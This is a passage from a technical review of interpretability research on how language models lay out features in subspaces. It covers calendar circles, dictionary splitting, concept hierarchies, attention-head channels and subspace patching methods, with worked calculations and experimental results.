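2. Estimate each word's direction in two ways. With labelled examples, average the activations on "Monday" and subtract the average over all seven days. With a dictionary, take the entries that are active on "Monday". The average includes everything that tends to accompany the word, while the dictionary may split or merge features, so agreement between the two is reassuring.
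3. Find the dimension of the span. After the subtraction, any seven words span at most six dimensions, so a plain count is of little use. A better measure is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It is 2 for seven points evenly spaced around a circle and 6 for seven perpendicular directions of equal length.
4. Measure the principal angles to the subspaces of other groups. For two random planes in 768 dimensions, the squared cosines average 2/768, or about 0.003.
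5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with random groups of real words and with groups matched for frequency.
6. Leave out one day, fit the subspace to the other six and measure how much of the seventh day's direction lies inside it. For a circle, nearly all of it should.

Evenly spread random vectors are too weak a control for step 5, because real feature directions don't spread evenly through the space. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the variance of the directions in a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b falls roughly as a power law across the first 100 principal components, with an exponent of −0.47. Within those 100 dimensions, otherwise random directions with this spread would have an average squared overlap about 1.4 times that of evenly spread ones. The exponent is about −0.25 in early and late layers, so the right baseline also depends on the layer.

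Step 4 is informative only if the method does not itself determine the angles between subspaces. DebugML describes a method that finds one subspace of concepts, removes it from the activations and repeats. Each search covers only what remains after the earlier removals, so the subspaces are always mutually orthogonal, and their orthogonality is not evidence about the network.

### Meaning and co-occurrence

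Words with related meanings often occur in the same texts, and co-occurrence alone can shape the directions. Features that are never active together can share dimensions at little cost, while features that predict each other can benefit from pointing the same way, as "Christmas" and "December" did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. To separate the two influences, one needs pairs in which meaning and co-occurrence disagree:

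| Pair | Meaning | Occur in the same text | Overlap expected from co-occurrence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Christmas", "December" | Related | More than chance | Positive |
| "newsletter", "copyright" | Unrelated | More than chance | Positive |
| "sidewalk", "pavement" | Nearly the same | Less than chance | Zero or negative |
| "sidewalk", "enzyme" | Unrelated | Less than chance | Zero or negative |

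The middle two rows distinguish the explanations. If directions follow meaning, the directions for the American and British words for the same thing should overlap, and those for the two words from website footers shouldn't.

A common measure of co-occurrence is the phi coefficient. If features i and j are active on shares p_i and p_j of inputs, and both are active on a share p_ij, it is

φ = (p_ij − p_i p_j) / √(p_i(1 − p_i) p_j(1 − p_j))

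*MetaSAEs* (2026) relies on φ because it adjusts for how often each feature is active, but the adjustment is incomplete. If one feature is active on 1% of inputs and another on 10%, φ is at most 0.30, even when the rarer one never appears without the other, so frequency-matched groups are still necessary.

Phi is also poor at detecting exclusivity. If two features are each active on 1% of tokens but never together, φ is only −0.01, close to the 0 expected for independent features. Raw counts show the difference much more clearly, because in a million tokens two such features would be active together about 100 times if they were independent and never if they were exclusive.

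The length of text used for counting also matters. Counts per token and counts per paragraph lead to opposite predictions for "Monday" and "Tuesday", as they did for the names of months.

Even these precautions can't completely separate meaning from the statistics of text. "Sidewalk" and "pavement" rarely occur together, but both occur near "street" and "walk", so a network could give them similar directions just by summarising the words around them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), described below, shows how much such statistics can explain.

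### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features without choosing any relations in advance. They grouped the entries of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by how similar their directions were. They then rebuilt the activations from each group's entries alone and examined the resulting cloud of points.

Two measurements then tested whether each cloud was irreducible, in the sense given earlier, or instead consisted of independent features or a mixture of features that are never active together:

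- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations of the axes. Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. A value near zero means that some rotation splits the feature into independent parts.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into one narrow band across the plane. In tests on invented data, the band held 64% of the points for a feature that was probably a mixture, and 18% for one that wasn't.

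A circle does well on both because, under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and no narrow band contains most of the points.

In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two measurements combined. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components because the first measures how strongly the feature is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

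Exclusivity can explain why the days share a plane, but not why they appear in calendar order. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and twelve months in almost 20 million, ignoring starting point and direction. Some relation between the days must therefore have set the order. Prieto and colleagues obtained a calendar circle from word co-occurrence alone, so the order need not come from a calculation.

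Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether models use the circles. They gave each model 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, which fits the idea that a circle can form in a model that doesn't use it for arithmetic.

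The intervention worked as follows:

1. Reduce the activations at the day's token to their five leading principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these to points on a circle, one per day.
3. Replace the circular part with the point for a different day, and everything else with its average over the prompts.
4. Measure the original answer's score minus the score of the answer that the new day would give.

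In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. It usually worked better than patching all five components. Further edits placed the point at many positions across the plane, and Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

The plane found by grouping dictionary entries also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference in scores was −2.01 with that plane and −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to the task. A negative value means that the new answer scored higher. When applied two layers earlier, the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.03), but the dictionary's plane still gave −2.32. This suggests that the dictionary's plane captures something more stable than a pattern fitted to 49 prompts.

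The edit shows that the plane is sufficient to determine the day in this task. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on the plane alone, because averaging everything else removes any other copy of the information. The experiment also provides little evidence about angles between groups. The simpler of the two grouping procedures cuts every link below a similarity threshold T, so directions in different groups overlap by less than T. The groups' subspaces can still be closer to each other than any pair of these directions. If each of two planes is spanned by two perpendicular directions and all four overlaps between the planes are T, the closest vectors in the two planes overlap by 2T.

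Other researchers have found the same circles with different methods. *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models* reports that Modell and colleagues (2025) recovered the weekday feature and found a two-dimensional arrangement of colour names. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the grouping method missed them.

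### Entries that are active together

In a project from summer 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped dictionary entries by when they are active instead of by their direction. They used dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 entries for GPT-2, and others for Gemma-2-2b. They measured the link between each pair of entries by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. They then removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 entries.

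Most dictionary entries ended up alone, and a small fraction formed clusters whose members were active together more often than expected if they were independent. Many other pairs were active together much less often than expected. The clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew.

One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a hub entry that is active in all of these phrases and several "spokes", including one for "some of" and one for "all of". Both of these spokes are active on "most of". Their relative strengths vary with the quantity, with the "some of" spoke stronger on "many of" and the "all of" spoke stronger on "almost all of". The position of an activation in this small subspace therefore has a graded meaning that a list of active entries does not show.

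The weekday cluster in the first layer of GPT-2 is similar. Its spokes, one for each day, form a ring in calendar order. The hub looks like a second "Tuesday" entry when examined alone, but within the cluster it separates "Monday" without a leading space from " Monday" with one. This produces nested rings, which the circle found by Engels and colleagues lacks.

A layout with one active feature per block rules out several active entries in one small subspace. It is less clear whether the model's own features are active together in this way. The clearest examples come from searching clusters of five to seven entries for interpretable ones. In a sparser dictionary for the same layer, with 22 active entries per token instead of about 80, the quantity cluster separated into more distinct categories. Part of the apparent blending therefore depends on how sparse the analyst makes the dictionary.

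Dictionary entries can have similar directions without being active together, as a cluster for number words shows. Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the words "one" to "ten" in the first layer of Gemma-2-2b. The entry whose direction was closest to the probe's responds most strongly to "one", but it was hardly ever active together with the other number entries, so it was not in their cluster. They suspect a fault in the dictionary, with more specific entries responding in some cases in place of a general one.

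### Categories and hierarchies

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed that a concept without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", corresponds to a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. They also proposed that a category with several members corresponds to the shape whose corners are its members' vectors. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that this shape is typically a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron.

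In a hierarchy of concepts, the vector for "bird" should also be the sum of the vector for "animal" and a perpendicular vector that distinguishes birds from other animals. An edit that turns one kind of animal into another would then leave the "animal" component unchanged.

Both patterns need controls, because unrelated words can produce them too. Any ten linearly independent directions are the corners of a simplex, and the directions of ten words in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. Training a classifier can also produce simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites the earlier finding that categories converge to the corners of a simplex in the last layer of classification networks.

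The right angle can result from averaging. Suppose a category has n members whose directions w_i have length 1, and every pair has the same overlap s. If one estimates the category's direction a as their average, then

⟨a, w_i⟩ = |a|² = (1 + (n − 1)s)/n

so ⟨a, w_i − a⟩ = 0, and the refinement w_i − a is exactly perpendicular to a. This is true for every s, including s = 0, which describes ten unrelated words. Shuffling the members between categories would therefore leave the right angles intact. This doesn't refute the account of Park and colleagues, but with such an estimate, perpendicularity alone can't support it.

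Testing on held-out members distinguishes a category from a set of unrelated words. Suppose the directions of any two members of a category have a cosine of 0.3. A new member's direction then has a cosine of 0.49 with the average of ten others. If the words are unrelated and their directions are orthogonal, a new word's cosine with the average is 0, but each of the ten words used in the average still has a cosine of 0.32 with it. Testing on those same ten words would therefore make unrelated words appear to share structure.

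*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* offers a simpler explanation for hierarchies, which is that they come from which words occur together. For symmetric branches of WordNet, a database of word meanings, it predicts how the words' vectors are arranged in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from nearby words. The first principal components separate the broadest branches, and later ones separate finer branches. The same pattern appears in language models, and it does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

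A category with two branches, one containing robin and sparrow and the other dog and cat, shows why. Suppose two words in the same branch overlap by s, and two in different branches by c. The variance along the axis that separates the branches is proportional to 1 + s − 2c, and the variance along each axis that separates two words in a branch is proportional to 1 − s. The first is larger whenever s is greater than c. The coarse division therefore comes first if robins resemble sparrows more than they resemble dogs, and co-occurrence with other words can produce that resemblance.

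Park and colleagues also studied only the unembedding layer, which turns the final activation vector into scores for the next token, and only concepts that fit in a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models (2026)* extends this work to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as an instance of a baseball player. Intermediate layers matter for the question of layout because the residual stream holds much more than a prediction of the next token.

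### Clusters at several scales

Relations between pairs of words are another kind of structure. If a model represents "capital of" by a fixed direction, subtracting Austria's vector from Vienna's should give roughly the same result as subtracting Switzerland's from Bern's. The four points then form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the differences have the same direction but different lengths.

Li and colleagues searched Gemma-2-2b for such shapes by grouping the differences between pairs of vectors. Among dictionary entries, they found mostly noise. In first-layer activations for words with known relations, the leading component of the differences mainly tracked word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, so it distorts the shape.

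Keeping only the dimensions that best separate the known relations, relative to the variation within each relation, greatly improved the shapes. But this procedure uses the relations as labels, and a small set of labelled pairs is easy to separate in 2,304 dimensions. Tests with shuffled labels and held-out pairs would be needed to tell how much of the improvement reflects structure already in the activations.

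At a larger scale, Li and colleagues compared the joint activity of dictionary entries with their directions. They ran 50,000 documents through a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, with an average of 41 active per token, and recorded which entries were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They then clustered the entries by φ into broad groups, which they call lobes. One lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics, another on short messages and dialogue, and a third on scientific papers.

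The lobes also occupied different regions of activation space. To check this, Li and colleagues used two controls:

- They clustered the entries again by direction alone. The match with the lobes was 954 standard deviations above the match after they shuffled the labels.
- They trained a classifier to predict an entry's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy on held-out entries was 74 standard deviations above that of a classifier given random directions.

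The match is certainly real, but these figures don't measure its strength, because even a modest tendency becomes very certain with 16,000 entries. The comparison is also with random directions, the easy control discussed above. The result shows that direction follows co-occurrence within a few hundred tokens, but it can't separate co-occurrence from meaning, because code and mathematics are alike in both respects. A few large regions are also not the same as subspaces with few dimensions of their own.

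### When a dictionary breaks a subspace into pieces

Most of this evidence depends on dictionaries, which can turn a single multi-dimensional feature into many near-duplicates. Dalili and Mahdavi give two reasons why this happens.

The first is geometric. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle, but the dictionary may use only one entry for it at a time. To keep the error below 10% of the radius, each entry can cover only 5.7° on either side, so the dictionary needs 32 entries. Two perpendicular axes would give zero error if both could be active at once, with negative values allowed. For a feature with r dimensions and k entries active at a time, where k is smaller than r, the number of entries needed grows at least in proportion to

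(t/ε)^((r−k)/k)

where t is the feature's size and ε the allowed error. With one active entry and four dimensions, halving the error can require eight times as many entries.

The second reason is that many autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the sum of their entries' values. A point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular entries needs a value of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. An additional entry along the diagonal could represent the same point with a value of 1, which reduces the penalty even though the dictionary can't represent anything new. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this is true of any extra direction inside the subspace when the penalty's weight is small enough and the feature is equally likely to point in any direction. Their proof doesn't cover autoencoders that fix the number of active entries.

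*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how the pressure that causes splitting can also merge "red" and "triangle" into one entry for red triangles. It can also cause absorption, in which a general entry stays inactive because a more specific one activates in its place. A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds that small dictionaries miss features, while large ones contain entries that combine simpler features. Groups that depend on a single dictionary size are therefore weak evidence about the model.

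Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, switches on whole groups of directions, like the block-sparse featurizers described earlier. An added penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. In the main test on GPT-2, the autoencoder had 4,096 groups of six directions and activated 20 groups, or 120 values, per token. The ordinary autoencoders it was compared with had the same total number of directions and the same number of active values.

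| Measurement on GPT-2 | Best ordinary autoencoder | Subspace-aware autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Complete absorption of first-letter features | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Prediction loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Score for predicting activity from a description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

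The concept families include weekdays, countries and animals. In the third row, a classifier has to identify a specific member of a family, such as Tuesday, from at most six numbers. The selection rule gives groups some advantage here because it picks the ordinary entries that best detect the whole family, which may not be the ones that best distinguish its members.

Edits in Mistral 7B give more direct evidence for the groups. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the month group's subspace lowered the probability of one from 86% to 41%. The same kind of edit for weekdays lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90% to 45%. In prompts that didn't call for such names, adding the matching group's vector at double strength raised their probabilities from about 5% to about 80%. Adding the other group's vector or random vectors of the same length never raised them above 12%.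 The removals still left substantial probabilities, so other directions must also contribute.

A group does not always match a single relation. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. This could be one subspace for time or four subspaces packed together. The analyst sets the group size, and reducing it from six to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%. The theoretical guarantee that one group recovers the right subspace covers only a single feature in isolation. Better scores show that grouping is a useful description of these families, but they do not establish where the boundaries between subspaces lie in the model.

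### Structure that superposition does not explain

In a 2024 essay written at Apollo Research, Jake Mendel argues that the arrangement of feature directions carries information that superposition does not account for. Suppose an autoencoder were perfect and researchers had described every feature and recorded when it is active. If superposition explained everything that mattered, giving each feature a random direction would produce an equally useful activation space. But the new space would no longer place the days in calendar order or related topics near each other, so later layers could not use those relations.

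According to the capacity formulas, a million random directions store a million features about as well as any arrangement can, so capacity gives no reason to put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Mendel considers three possibilities: a separate explanation for each shape, a theory of how features are arranged that adds to superposition, or a new theory that replaces it. He illustrates the last with a space in which distance measures similarity of meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near other sentences about boats and near sentences about blue things. An autoencoder would find clusters for both, but they would only be a consequence of how the space is organised.

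Later work by Prieto and colleagues found ordered months and topic clusters in their networks, which shows that a theory of superposition can explain some of the structure if it includes correlations. A review posted with the essay objects that this concedes the argument, because a full list of correlations contains nearly everything of interest about the arrangement. Correlations also can't explain the same researchers' map of cities, which came from the network's calculation.

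### Two valid lists for one subspace

Another objection applies even when every direction on a list is correct. A model might have a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", in a subspace of 50 dimensions. Fifty directions for attributes, such as size and furriness, could span the same subspace. Each animal would then be a combination of these attributes.

Some circuits read the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants, while others read the furriness direction to work out whether someone with an allergy is at risk. The model therefore uses both the animals and the attributes as features, and a linear readout can find either. But the activation vector is the sum of either the animal features or the attribute features, so adding up all 1,050 would count everything twice.

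Describing circuits using only the list of animals or only the list of attributes makes half of them look complicated. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections when described in terms of animals, and a circuit that stores a fact about cats has fifty when described in terms of attributes. A dictionary could include all 1,050 directions and give each feature half its proper value, but every circuit would then appear to depend on both lists.

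A model that represents an elephant only as a sum of attributes could still add "tiny" to it, with interference of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Critics of the example argue that such an elephant is not a feature in its own right, because the model couldn't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes. The model couldn't add many attributes at once, but the same limit applies to random directions in a space of this size. For a thousand random features in 50 dimensions, the threshold formula gives k < 50/(8 ln 1,000), or about 0.9. Even one active animal is slightly above this limit, so such a subspace would work best if only one animal were active at a time and later layers compared the animals' readings.

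The example is a weaker objection to subspaces than to lists of directions, because both lists span the same 50 dimensions. Attributes that several topics share are the problem for subspaces. If the model uses the same size direction for animals, houses and economies, the subspaces for those topics all contain that direction. The smallest principal angle between any two of them is then zero, however different their other 49 dimensions are. An average can hide this, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, one shared direction raises the average squared cosine between two such subspaces only from about 0.01 to 0.03. Step 4 of the test therefore has to examine every angle separately.

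Labels such as "animal" can't determine whether a shared direction belongs to one topic or several. Knowing that the features add up in the activation vector isn't enough either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make their effects on the output reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. An alternative is to start with the circuits and define features as the directions they read and write.

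## Whether subspaces follow circuits

A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that together carry out one identifiable computation. A well-studied example completes prompts such as "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it in GPT-2 Small in 2022 and named the task indirect object identification. Huang and Hahn describe how information moves through it:

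1. At the word after the first "John", some heads write that the previous word was "John".
2. At the second "John", other heads find the first one and write its position, meaning whether it came before or after "Mary". Some also write the name.
3. At the last word of the prompt, inhibition heads copy this position and name from the second "John".
4. Mover heads use both to avoid "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

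The circuit works the same way for any two names, so if subspaces follow circuits, there should be a subspace for the position of the repeated name, whichever name that is. A search for a "John" subspace or a "people" subspace could miss it.

### Heads read and write in few dimensions

An attention head in GPT-2 Small compresses the 768 entries of the residual stream to 64 numbers and later expands 64 numbers back to 768, so everything it writes lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. It also reads from at most 64 dimensions each for its queries, keys and values. Comparing queries with keys determines how much the head attends to each earlier position, and the values determine what it copies. An earlier head can influence a later one if the directions it writes overlap with the directions the later head reads.

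Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for this overlap in their *Mathematical Framework*. For a writing matrix W and a reading matrix R, it is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that C² is an average of the squared cosines between the two heads' directions, weighted by how strongly each head uses them. For randomly oriented heads it averages exactly 1/d.

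In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed this score for pairs of heads that earlier work had shown to interact. The pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. This can happen when heads share only one of the many directions they use. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally, share exactly one of them, and otherwise point at random. C is then 0.039, against 0.036 for two heads that share nothing, because the other directions contribute most of the score.

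Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each reading along one direction and writing along another. In the calculation above, the shared component alone has a C² of 1/64, which is 12 times the chance level. Individual components also stood out in the real heads. For links to mover head 9.9, one component of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components. A head that detects repeated words influenced an inhibition head mainly through two components.

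These channels affect behaviour. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more the mover head attends to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the best-matched component from an inhibition head typically reduced this difference by 7–14%, although it had little effect for one of the four heads. They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a point on the component's line. Moving the point one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and the other way the second, regardless of which names they were. Random heads and other components didn't have this effect.

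So in this circuit a one-dimensional channel carries a position. Merullo and colleagues found no such low-dimensional channel for another kind of connection, key composition, in the one case they examined.

### A small channel that gets crowded

The same channel helps GPT-2 with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of N objects, then a shuffled list with one missing, and asked for the missing one. With more than two objects, moving along a single component mostly switched the mover head between the first and last objects. A linear readout would behave like this, because if each object's score is its position along a line multiplied by the same number, only the objects at the two ends can have the highest score.

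Three components together gave much finer control. The three-dimensional space they span divided into wedge-shaped regions, one for each place in the list, and new wedges appeared as the list grew. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up. Moving the activations into a suitable region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four.

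This looks like the crowding that the capacity formulas describe, but dimension alone doesn't explain a limit of ten. Ten directions can fit in three dimensions with at least 66° between any two, and the head only has to pick out one object at a time. The limit must also depend on how the model places the objects and how precisely its heads can set a position among them.

### Low rank does not make channels orthogonal

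Each head writes to a small subspace, so heads can use separate channels, but they don't have to. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. The 12 heads of one layer could write to orthogonal 64-dimensional subspaces, which would exactly fill the 768-dimensional residual stream. All 144 heads would need 9,216 dimensions, 12 times as many as there are, so they can't all have orthogonal subspaces of that size. However, some heads can use fewer than 64 dimensions, and later heads can reuse dimensions whose contents no longer matter.

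Wang compared every pair of heads with what random orientation would give. The table shows the share of pairs in GPT-2 Small that differ from chance by at least two standard deviations.

| What the later head reads the signal for | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

Pairs below chance are closer to orthogonal than random heads would be. Training aligns some pairs of heads and separates others. Across seven models, 70–89% of pairs were far above or below chance, compared with 2–3% on either side before training. In two Pythia models, strong overlap appeared within the first thousand training steps, and below-chance overlap appeared only after that.

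These figures show that the departures from chance are real, but not how large they are. Among the key pairs below chance, the median departure was eight standard deviations. If both heads spread their weight evenly over 64 directions, that puts C² only about 16% below the chance level, whereas orthogonal channels would have a C² of zero. Uneven weights would make the departure from chance larger, but an "avoidant" pair can still overlap considerably.

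Coupled heads tend to share a function. Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 Small by their couplings alone, and one group of 30 contained all five known induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Freezing the outputs of the whole group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence, compared with 60.8% for the five induction heads alone and a median of 1.9% for matched random groups.

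Another of Wang's experiments suggests that circuits share dimensions. He pooled the reading and writing directions of all heads, took the ten directions that they use most, and kept the plane spanned by the two most tied to position. Deleting this plane at every layer removed 82–96% of the copying ability in six models, while deleting a random plane removed at most 3%. But the deletion also damaged ordinary text prediction. It raised the loss by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 Small, which cuts the typical probability of the right next token by a factor of five. In Pythia-6.9B the loss rose by 8.6 nats, a factor of more than 5,000. Much else in the models also depends on this plane, so it isn't reserved for the copying circuit.

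### Patching a subspace

Overlapping weights show only that two heads could communicate. Shi and colleagues place claims about features on a scale from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation, and a claim near the upper end needs an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Subspace patching is such an intervention. In symbols, it replaces h with

h + P(h′ − h)

where h′ comes from another prompt and P projects onto the chosen subspace.

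A second prompt swaps the first two names in the prompt about Mary and John: "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". The correct answer to both is "Mary". Huang and Hahn patch the vector at the second "John", after layer 6 (counting from 0).

"John" first appears as the second of the two names in the original prompt and as the first in the other prompt. If the patched subspace holds this position, the later heads receive a signal to avoid the first name. That name is "Mary" in the original prompt, so the model shifts towards "John", an answer neither prompt would give without patching. If the subspace holds only the repeated name, patching changes nothing, because both prompts repeat "John".

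The effect is the drop in the difference between the two names' scores. If "Mary" leads by 3 before the patch and trails by 1 after it, the effect is 4. The patch is applied after layer 6, when the heads that write the position have finished and the heads that read it have not begun. An earlier patch might be overwritten, and a later one might come after the information has been used.

### Searching for the subspace of a chosen variable

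Someone with a hypothesis about a circuit can search for a subspace that fits it. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, starts with a simple causal model of the task and a variable in it, such as the position of the repeated name. For each pair of prompts, the causal model gives the answer expected if that variable took its value from the second prompt and everything else came from the first. The method then learns a rotation of activation space so that replacing a fixed number of the rotated coordinates with their values from the second prompt produces the expected answers as often as possible. Those coordinates span the candidate subspace, which the researcher can test on new prompts.

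The rotation can use any directions, so the search can find a variable that is spread over hundreds of neurons. But Huang and Hahn point out that someone has to anticipate the mechanism first. A successful search also doesn't show how the space is laid out, because it locates one variable without checking what else uses the same dimensions. Two separate searches could return overlapping subspaces.

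### When a patch works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises a more basic objection. A patch can have the same effect on the output as changing a feature, but do so by activating a dormant pathway that the model doesn't use on normal inputs.

Suppose h has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the feature, but nothing later uses it. The second strongly affects the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. Patching either coordinate on its own does not change the output. If we then patch along the diagonal between them, from an input at (1, 0) into one at (−1, 0), the difference is (2, 0) and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched vector is (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1. The diagonal appears to carry the feature because patching along it turns a difference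 in the unused first coordinate into a change in the second, which never varies on normal inputs.

A search for the largest effect can easily find such diagonals. Makelov and colleagues ask for further evidence that the model normally uses the subspace, but they don't conclude that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended alignment search in a 2024 reply. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition of Makelov and colleagues. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The reply weakens the proposed test for illusions more than it weakens the two-dimensional example, which is simple algebra. How often trained models contain such dormant directions is an empirical question that a large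 patching effect can't settle.

Choosing the subspace without looking at patching effects is a useful safeguard. Merullo and colleagues identified their inhibition channels from the weights and then patched them. The patch removed 97.5% of the score difference between the names on average and reversed the model's choice in 35% of cases. A direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised for the task removed 111.5% and reversed 45.1%, while the figures for their baseline were −8% and 0%. The channels came close to the optimised direction without a search for the largest effect, which makes a dormant pathway a less likely explanation.

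### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn try to find all of a layer's subspaces at once, using only activations. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, relies on the pattern that mutually exclusive features leave in the data.

The game example from the first section shows the idea if the feature values vary between 0 and 1. Every activation then falls on one of three spokes in the plane of the throws. Pairing the coin axis with one axis of the throw plane instead spreads the points over an area. With 10,000 points, the nearest neighbour is typically about 1/10,000 of the length away if the points lie along a line, but about 1/100 of the side away if they are spread over a square. Correct splits therefore put each point much closer to its nearest neighbour.

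For GPT-2 Small, the method works as follows:

1. Rotate the activations with a 768 × 768 matrix, and split the rotated coordinates into 24 parts of 32 dimensions.
2. For each activation and each part, find the activation that is closest within that part. In the best setting, the search covers about 410,000 candidates.
3. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce these distances, while keeping the matrix orthogonal.
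4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two parts and divide it by the sum of their dimensions. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold.
5. Continue until no pair is above the threshold.

Information theory gives a second reason to minimise these distances. One can estimate the entropy H of a set of points, a measure of how spread out they are, from the distances between nearest neighbours. The total correlation between the parts is

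ΣH(part) − H(whole space)

A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so reducing the entropy of the parts also makes them less dependent on one another. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, while their method uses the distance itself. On this interpretation, the method can look for independent parts even where features aren't strictly exclusive.

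This also lets them answer Makelov and colleagues. In the two-dimensional example, both diagonal coordinates depend on the same varying number, so each determines the other. A method that looks for independent parts would avoid splitting the space along those diagonals. They also patch in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than inside a layer.

### Five tests in GPT-2 Small

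Huang and Hahn tested the parts on two known circuits. Four tests use the circuit for Mary and John. The fifth uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. In each test, they patched one part at a time and measured how the effects were spread across the parts.

Their measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if all parts have the same effect. If only one of S parts has any effect, it is (S − 1)/S, or 0.92 for 13 parts. Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 good. A part might have a large effect just because it has more dimensions or variance, so they also calculate the coefficient after dividing each effect by the part's number of dimensions, and again after dividing by its variance.

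For comparison, they grouped the entries of a sparse autoencoder by direction, following the method of Engels and colleagues, and turned the groups into orthogonal subspaces. The last column gives the raw coefficient for these subspaces.

| Information patched | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Autoencoder groups, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
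| Position of repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Position of repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Repeated name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Neighbour distance minimisation averaged 0.71 over all five tests and all three versions, compared with 0.56 for the autoencoder groups and 0.21 for random rotations. Splits based on principal components reached at most 0.38.

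The previous token is the clearest case. Patching one 64-dimensional part had an effect of 3.60, compared with 0.03 for the next strongest part. For the starting year, patching one 64-dimensional part lowered the probability of a valid ending by 29.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the next. In each case, most of the effect came from a twelfth of the space. The results in layer 8 are weaker. Raw effects there were more concentrated in the autoencoder groups than in the parts the new method found, and the new method's advantage comes from the two adjusted versions of the effects.

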